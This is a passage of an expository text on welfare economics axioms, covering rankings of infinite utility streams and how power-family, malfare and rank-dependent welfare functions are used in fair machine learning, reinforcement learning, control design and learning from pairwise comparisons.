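Finite anonymity is consistent with strict Pareto. Rearranging the utilities of finitely many people leaves their total unchanged and doesn't affect anyone else, so it can't be a Pareto improvement. Together, the two axioms give a version of the Suppes-Sen grading principle for infinite populations, under which u is at least as good as v if finitely many swaps can turn u into a vector in which everyone has at least as much as in v.

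This principle leaves many pairs unranked. From now on, the numbers in each stream stand for successive generations, starting with the first. Finite anonymity doesn't determine how (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) compares with (0, 1, 0, 1, ...), because it would take infinitely many swaps to turn one into the other. One proposal is the catching-up criterion, under which a stream is at least as good as another if its running total is at least as high from some generation onwards. The running totals are 1, 1, 2, 2 and so on for the first stream, and 0, 1, 1, 2 and so on for the second, so the first is better. If we check the totals only after every second generation, the streams tie.

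The most common rule in economics violates even finite anonymity. It multiplies each generation's utility by a factor that shrinks with time and adds up the results. Tjalling Koopmans derived this discounted sum from five conditions, including an independence condition for generations, so the rule satisfies independence but favours earlier generations. Lauwers (2014), in *The axiomatic approach to the ranking of infinite streams*, illustrates the effect with a forest. One plan gives every generation 0.25 forever. Another gives n generations 0.1 each, gives the next n generations 1 each while they cut the forest down, and leaves everyone afterwards with 0. If n is 79, the discount is 1% per generation and the weights add up to 1, the second plan scores 0.30 and the first 0.25, so the planner chooses to destroy the forest.

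### Rankings without numbers or formulas

Strict Pareto and finite anonymity don't contradict each other, but no welfare function can represent an ordering that satisfies both. The economists Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra published this result in 2003. The proof is much like our proof that no welfare function represents leximin, and it uses only utilities of 0 and 1.

The generations can be matched one-to-one with the fractions between 0 and 1. For any real number x between 0 and 1, let u(x) be the stream that gives 1 to generations whose fraction is below x and 0 to the rest. Let v(x) be the same stream with one more generation raised from 0 to 1. By strict Pareto, v(x) is better than u(x), so a welfare function W would give it a higher value, leaving a gap between W(u(x)) and W(v(x)).

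If y is greater than x, infinitely many generations have 1 in u(y) but 0 in u(x). If the extra 1 in v(x) isn't with one of them, a single swap can move it there. Then u(y) gives every generation at least as much as the rearranged v(x), and some generations more, so u(y) is better than v(x). The gap for y therefore lies entirely above the gap for x, and W can't exist for the same reason as with leximin.

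Peter Diamond had already shown in 1965 that no ordering of infinite streams satisfies continuity, strict Pareto and finite anonymity, a result he credited to Menahem Yaari. It also follows from the proof above, because any continuous ordering of these streams that satisfies strict Pareto can be represented by a welfare function.

Without continuity, some complete orderings satisfy the other two axioms, strict Pareto and finite anonymity. The proof that they exist uses the axiom of choice, which guarantees that certain objects exist without providing a way to construct them. Lauwers and William Zame showed independently that no explicit definition gives such an ordering.

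Lauwers concludes that only rankings we can define should play a part in ethical discussion, so we have to give up completeness or weaken one of the axioms. This seems right for anyone who wants to use a ranking, since a planner can't consult one that nobody can describe. The grading principle and the catching-up criterion give up completeness.

### The long-run average

Nakamura (2026), in *The Cesàro average criterion on infinite utility streams and its extensions*, weakens strict Pareto instead. The resulting rule ranks streams by their long-run average, which is the limit of the average over the first T generations as T grows. For streams that have such a limit, it is the only ordering that satisfies five conditions:

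- Finite anonymity.
- Uniform Pareto: a stream is better if every generation gains at least some fixed positive amount.
- Continuity, where a small change means a small change for every generation at once.
- One-generation additivity: adding the same number to one generation's utility in both streams doesn't change their ranking.
- Mean consistency: suppose we keep the first T generations of each stream and give every later generation the average of those T. If the first stream is at least as good after this change for every large enough T, it is also at least as good as it stands.

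One-generation additivity makes the zero of each generation's scale arbitrary. Together with anonymity, it makes any transfer between two generations neutral if their total stays the same, as in the earlier argument for the plain sum.

Now suppose that u has a higher long-run average than v. Then for every large enough T, the average of the first T generations is also higher in u, by some amount d. As mean consistency describes, we keep the first T generations of u and v and give every later generation the average of those T. Neutral transfers among the first T generations of v can then give each of them exactly d less than in u, and every later generation already has d less. By uniform Pareto, the changed version of u is better than the changed version of v for every large T. Mean consistency then implies that u itself is at least as good as v. To show that u is strictly better, we first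 subtract a small amount from every generation in u and repeat the argument.

In the forest example, the long-run averages are 0.25 and 0, so the planner keeps the forest. The rule also satisfies independence, because a generation with the same utility in both streams affects both averages equally.

But the long-run average satisfies independence partly because no single generation affects it. If we raise the first million generations from misery to bliss and change nothing afterwards, the average stays the same. The rule therefore neglects every finite stretch of time, including the lives of all the people whom anyone alive today will ever meet, whereas discounting neglects the distant future. Nakamura shows that the rule is compatible with the catching-up criterion, and a planner could use that criterion to break ties, though this would give up continuity.

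Some streams have no long-run average. Suppose one generation has 1, the next two have 0, the next four have 1, the next eight have 0, and so on. The average then keeps moving between about 1/3 and 2/3. Nakamura proves that the same five conditions can hold for all bounded streams, including these, but more than one ordering then satisfies them.

Finally, the long-run average depends on the order in which we count. The stream (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) has an average of 1/2. Because it contains infinitely many 1s and infinitely many 0s, we can rearrange it into (1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, ...), which has an average of 1/3. Time provides a natural order for generations, but people scattered across an infinite universe may have no such order, in which case different ways of counting the same lives would give different averages.

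## The axioms in the design of algorithms

Software increasingly makes or guides decisions that affect many people, such as who gets a loan or whose solar output a grid operator reduces. Its designers have to choose an objective, and in the late 2010s some computer scientists began to take objectives from welfare economics.

Most earlier work on fair algorithms tried to equalize a quantity, such as the error rate, between people or groups. In *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance*, Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues (2018) objected that judging models by equality alone can lead to choosing one that is worse for almost everyone. For example, one model might give five people a benefit of 0.8 each, while another gives them 0.78, 0.9, 0.92, 1.1 and 1.3. The first is equal, but under the second four people have more and the fifth has only 0.02 less. The sum of the square roots of the benefits is higher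 for the second model (4.98) than for the first (4.47).

They look for the most accurate model whose welfare is above a chosen minimum. Welfare is the average of b^α, where b is a person's benefit and α is between 0 and 1. This measure belongs to the power family, which they derive from anonymity, independence and invariance to a common unit. In their experiments, raising the minimum made predictions less accurate but narrowed the differences in error rates between social groups.

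When the model predicts a number, such as a salary, a person's benefit is the prediction minus what they deserve, plus 1, so anonymity applies to benefits, not salaries. The data fix what each person deserves whichever model we choose, so we can't make people less deserving and count that as an improvement, which was the earlier worry about building desert into the index. But the data may be wrong. If employers have always underpaid someone and that pay is recorded in the data as what they deserve, a low prediction counts as a full benefit.

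### Spreading safety information

Rahmattalabi, Jabbari and colleagues (2020), in *Fair Influence Maximization*, used the power family to design campaigns in which a planner picks a limited number of volunteers as peer leaders to spread health or safety information. Whoever learns the information passes it to each contact with a fixed probability, so well-connected communities are easier to reach. A community's utility is the share of its members expected to be reached. Maximizing the total number of people reached can leave minorities out, so the planner maximizes a power sum, in which a lower α gives more priority to communities with low reach.

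The case study is Sitka, an Alaskan town with frequent landslides and more than 8,000 residents. From interviews and voter lists, the researchers identified 5,940 people in 16 communities, defined by age, politics and time of arrival. They simulated friendship networks using connection rates estimated from the interviews. Depending on α, the gap in reach between the best- and worst-served communities ranged from 4% to 26%. Compared with a plan that ignored fairness, total reach fell by 36% at the smallest gap and 5% at the largest. Maximizing the reach of the worst-served community reduced total reach by over 40% in some cases.

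### A mistake about the zero point

The paper errs in deriving the power family from strict Pareto, anonymity, independence and invariance to a common change of both unit and zero. By Maskin's theorem, these axioms and continuity allow only the plain sum, which has no aversion to inequality. The power family requires the weaker axiom that Heidari and colleagues used, invariance to a common change of unit.

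The experiments don't depend on this derivation, but a designer who trusted it could overlook the choice of zero. Suppose two communities are the same size, half of each already knows what to do in a landslide, and the campaign reaches informed and uninformed people at the same rate. One plan reaches 10% of one community and 90% of the other, while a second plan reaches 40% of each. If utility is the share of a community that the campaign reaches, the product rule favours the second plan. If utility is the share who know what to do afterwards, the first plan gives 55% and 95%, the second gives 70% in each, and the rule favours the first. The preference reverses, as it did for A and B after a common shift.

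The two measures differ only in their unit and zero, so under the paper's axiom they could never conflict. The designer therefore has to decide whether zero means that the campaign reached nobody or that nobody is informed. The "plus 1" in Heidari's measure of benefit also sets a zero, and a different constant could change which model has more welfare.

### When the individuals are groups

Rahmattalabi and colleagues start with a sum over people, but give everyone the average utility of their community. If community c has Nc members and average utility uc, the sum becomes

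N1·g(u1) + N2·g(u2) + ... ,

with one term per community. Anonymity still holds between people, but it no longer holds between communities. Sitka's largest community in the study has 693 members and its smallest has 112. Reaching 40% of the largest and 10% of the smallest informs about 288 people, while the reverse informs about 114. A rule that treated these plans as equally good would give each member of the small community about six times the weight of a member of the large one.

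Averages also don't reflect inequality within a community. A planner with a strictly concave g who uses averages will therefore overrate plans that reach only the best-connected members of each community.

Group size also matters for another principle in the paper, which compares plans that differ in the placement of one leader. A plan must be ranked higher if it has a smaller gap and reaches at least as many people. Rahmattalabi and colleagues prove that no welfare function with their other properties always satisfies this principle. Moving one leader can affect every linked community and might, for example, change reach from 10%, 50%, 50% and 90% to 11%, 11%, 89% and 89%. If the communities are the same size, the total stays the same and the gap shrinks, but the sum of the square roots of reach falls from 2.68 to 2.55.

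They also state that the conflict disappears if no links connect the communities. Moving a leader then changes reach in only two communities, and independence lets us ignore the others. If these two are the same size and the move narrows the gap in reach between them without reducing their total, the lower level must have risen, so the move raises welfare under any strictly concave g.

But the claim can fail when the communities differ in size. Suppose the move raises reach from 1 person to 10 in a community of 10 and lowers it from 20 to 11 in a community of 90, while a third community is fully reached under both plans. The total stays the same and the gap shrinks from 90% to 88%, but the sum of the first two communities' weighted square roots falls from 45.6 to 41.5, because most of the people concerned are in the community where reach fell.

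### Minimizing harm

Cousins (2021), in *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning*, builds group weights into the axioms. In this version of anonymity, permuting the groups' utilities leaves welfare unchanged if each group's weight moves with its utility. The axiom is like the one that let Smith and Jones exchange characters as well as utilities, and the only thing it rules out is favouring a group because of its name. The weights also ensure that splitting a group into two parts with the same utility doesn't change welfare.

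Two further axioms fix the units. Doubling every utility must double welfare, and welfare must be 1 if every group has 1. Welfare is then a power mean:

(w1·u1^p + w2·u2^p + ...)^(1/p),

where the weights add up to 1. (The case p = 0 is the weighted geometric mean.) One step in Cousins's theorem derives the additive form from strict Pareto, anonymity and continuity alone. It needs independence too, since rank-dependent sums satisfy the other three.

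Machine learning usually minimizes losses, such as error rates, instead of maximizing utilities. Cousins therefore applies the same axioms to losses and calls the result malfare. To favour the worse-off, p must be at most 1 for welfare but at least 1 for malfare. One might expect the two approaches to be equivalent if we define utility as 1 minus the loss, but they can choose different models:

| | Error rates of two equal groups | Sum of squared errors | Product of accuracies |
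|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 1% and 5% | 0.00260 | 0.941 |
| Second model | 3.5% and 3.5% | 0.00245 | 0.931 |

Minimizing squared errors selects the second model, and maximizing the product of accuracies selects the first. In the first model, one group's error rate is five times the other's, but the ratio of their accuracies, 99% and 95%, is close to 1. The inequality therefore has little effect on a welfare function that responds to proportional differences in accuracy.

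Adjusting the powers can't remove the difference in general. Multiplying all losses by the same positive number doesn't change a malfare ranking, and the same is true of utilities and a welfare ranking. Because the two scales have different zeros, a rule with both properties would also give the same ranking after we add the same amount to everyone's utility. The plain sum is the only additive rule that meets all these conditions. Cousins finds just one other exception, the extreme case where minimizing the largest loss is the same as maximizing the smallest utility.

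Malfare is also easier to estimate from a sample. Suppose everyone in one group has utility 1, while each member of another has utility 1 with probability 0.0001 and 0 otherwise. A sample of 1,000 from the second group will usually contain only zeros, so we estimate its average as 0 and are wrong by only 0.0001. But if the groups have equal weight, the true geometric mean of their averages is 0.01, and we estimate it as 0. If the second group has a weight of 0.1, the true value is about 0.40 and the estimate is still 0. Fair malfare functions don't magnify errors in this way.

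Cousins tested malfare on a standard task, predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, with five racial groups as the individuals. Ordinary training, with p = 1, served small and traditionally marginalized groups poorly. As p increased, the training loss fell mainly for Black people at first (9.64% of the data) and then for Native Americans (0.96%). The gains for the smallest groups carried over less well to new data, since a few hundred examples are too few to learn from reliably.

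### Learning systems that give up independence

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. If its actions affect several users, it can keep a separate total for each, and the designer needs a welfare function to compare the lists of totals. Siddique, Li and Cao (2026), in *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, require strict Pareto, anonymity and a strict Pigou-Dalton principle, and then use a rank-dependent sum. For positive totals, the sum of square roots also satisfies all three conditions. Independence, which they don't require, would rule out the rank-dependent sum, because how much of B's reward the program gives up for A can change when C's total rises.

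The rank-dependent sum is attractive partly for computational reasons. As long as the order of the users stays the same, it is a weighted sum, which existing methods can maximize. Cousins (2023), in *Algorithms and Analysis for Optimizing Robust Objectives in Fair Machine Learning*, gives another reason. We can assign weights of 3, 2 and 1 to three people in six ways, and the rank-dependent sum is always the lowest of the six totals. For (1, 9, 10) it is 31, while the highest is 49. Maximizing it therefore maximizes the total under the least favourable assignment, so standard techniques for worst-case problems apply. These are good engineering reasons, but they are not relevant to whether C's level should matter.

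In *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*, a second paper from the same group, Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026) correct a program after training. They add a small network that shifts the program towards actions that increase welfare, given what each user has received so far. They apply the rank-dependent sum to expected totals because they hold that averaging welfare over outcomes can't guarantee fairness. But this ex ante method also gives only a weak guarantee, since a coin toss that gives everything to one of two users counts as perfectly fair.

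### Control engineering

Control engineers design systems that adjust themselves in response to measurements, such as power grids and data networks. In Hall, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Welfarist Control Design*, the engineer first decides which comparisons between people are meaningful and then derives the objective. One example is a grid that can't accept all the power its customers' solar panels produce:

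| What the operator can compare | Objective | Effect on solar owners |
|---|---|---|
| Who is worse off | Minimize the largest cost | Equal cuts |
| Gains and losses | Minimize the total cost | Smallest total cut |
| Only each owner's own gains over a worst case | Maximize the product of those gains | Cuts in proportion to what each owner can supply count most |

Their axioms are a Pareto condition, binary independence and continuity. Anonymity is optional, because some users may have a prior claim or represent many people. Independence of unconcerned individuals isn't among the axioms, which matters most when both levels and differences are comparable. The engineer may then add a measure of inequality, such as one based on the Gini coefficient, to the average cost. Maskin's theorem, which also assumes this independence, rules out such a term.

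The engineer must also decide whether to apply the rule to each occasion separately or to each person's total. Suppose two people have to do a task twice. Each time, one of them can do it alone with 10 units of effort, or they can share it with 8 units each. If we minimize the largest individual effort each time, they should share, because 8 is less than 10. If we minimize the largest total, they should take turns, because each then spends 10 units in total instead of 16.

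Adding up costs over time relies on compensation that may never arrive. Hall and colleagues describe an energy plan that gives one household no grid power at first and makes up for it later. But controllers that make such plans usually carry out only the first step before calculating a new plan. If each new plan also postpones the household's grid power, the household could go without it indefinitely.

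### What pairwise comparisons can miss

Designers can try to learn a welfare function from people's judgements instead of choosing one themselves. A common method, also used to train language models, is to show someone two options for a single case and ask which is better. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) shows that this method can miss a concern for equality entirely.

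Suppose a rule will allocate two equally valuable goods between A and B, and we ask an egalitarian who should get the first one. The egalitarian will choose whoever won't get the second. If the question doesn't mention the second good, the reasons for choosing A and B are equally strong and cancel out. Flanigan and Si prove that when a priority cancels in this way in every question, someone who holds it gives the same pattern of answers as someone who doesn't, provided that the respondent treats all the possibilities for the other cases alike. Asking more questions of the same kind therefore doesn't reveal whether the respondent holds the priority.

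This kind of separability concerns cases, whereas independence of unconcerned individuals concerns people. If we rank allocations by the sum of the square roots of people's total benefits, independence holds. But the score is 2 if A and B get one good each and 1.41 if one of them gets both, so we can't decide who should get the first good without knowing who gets the second. Among additive welfare functions of people's totals, only the plain sum lets us judge each case separately. A system that learns from isolated comparisons may therefore miss the priority for the worse-off that a concave g expresses.

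Flanigan and Si suggest asking people directly about their priorities and using the answers to interpret their comparisons. In the example, it would also help to say who will get the second good.
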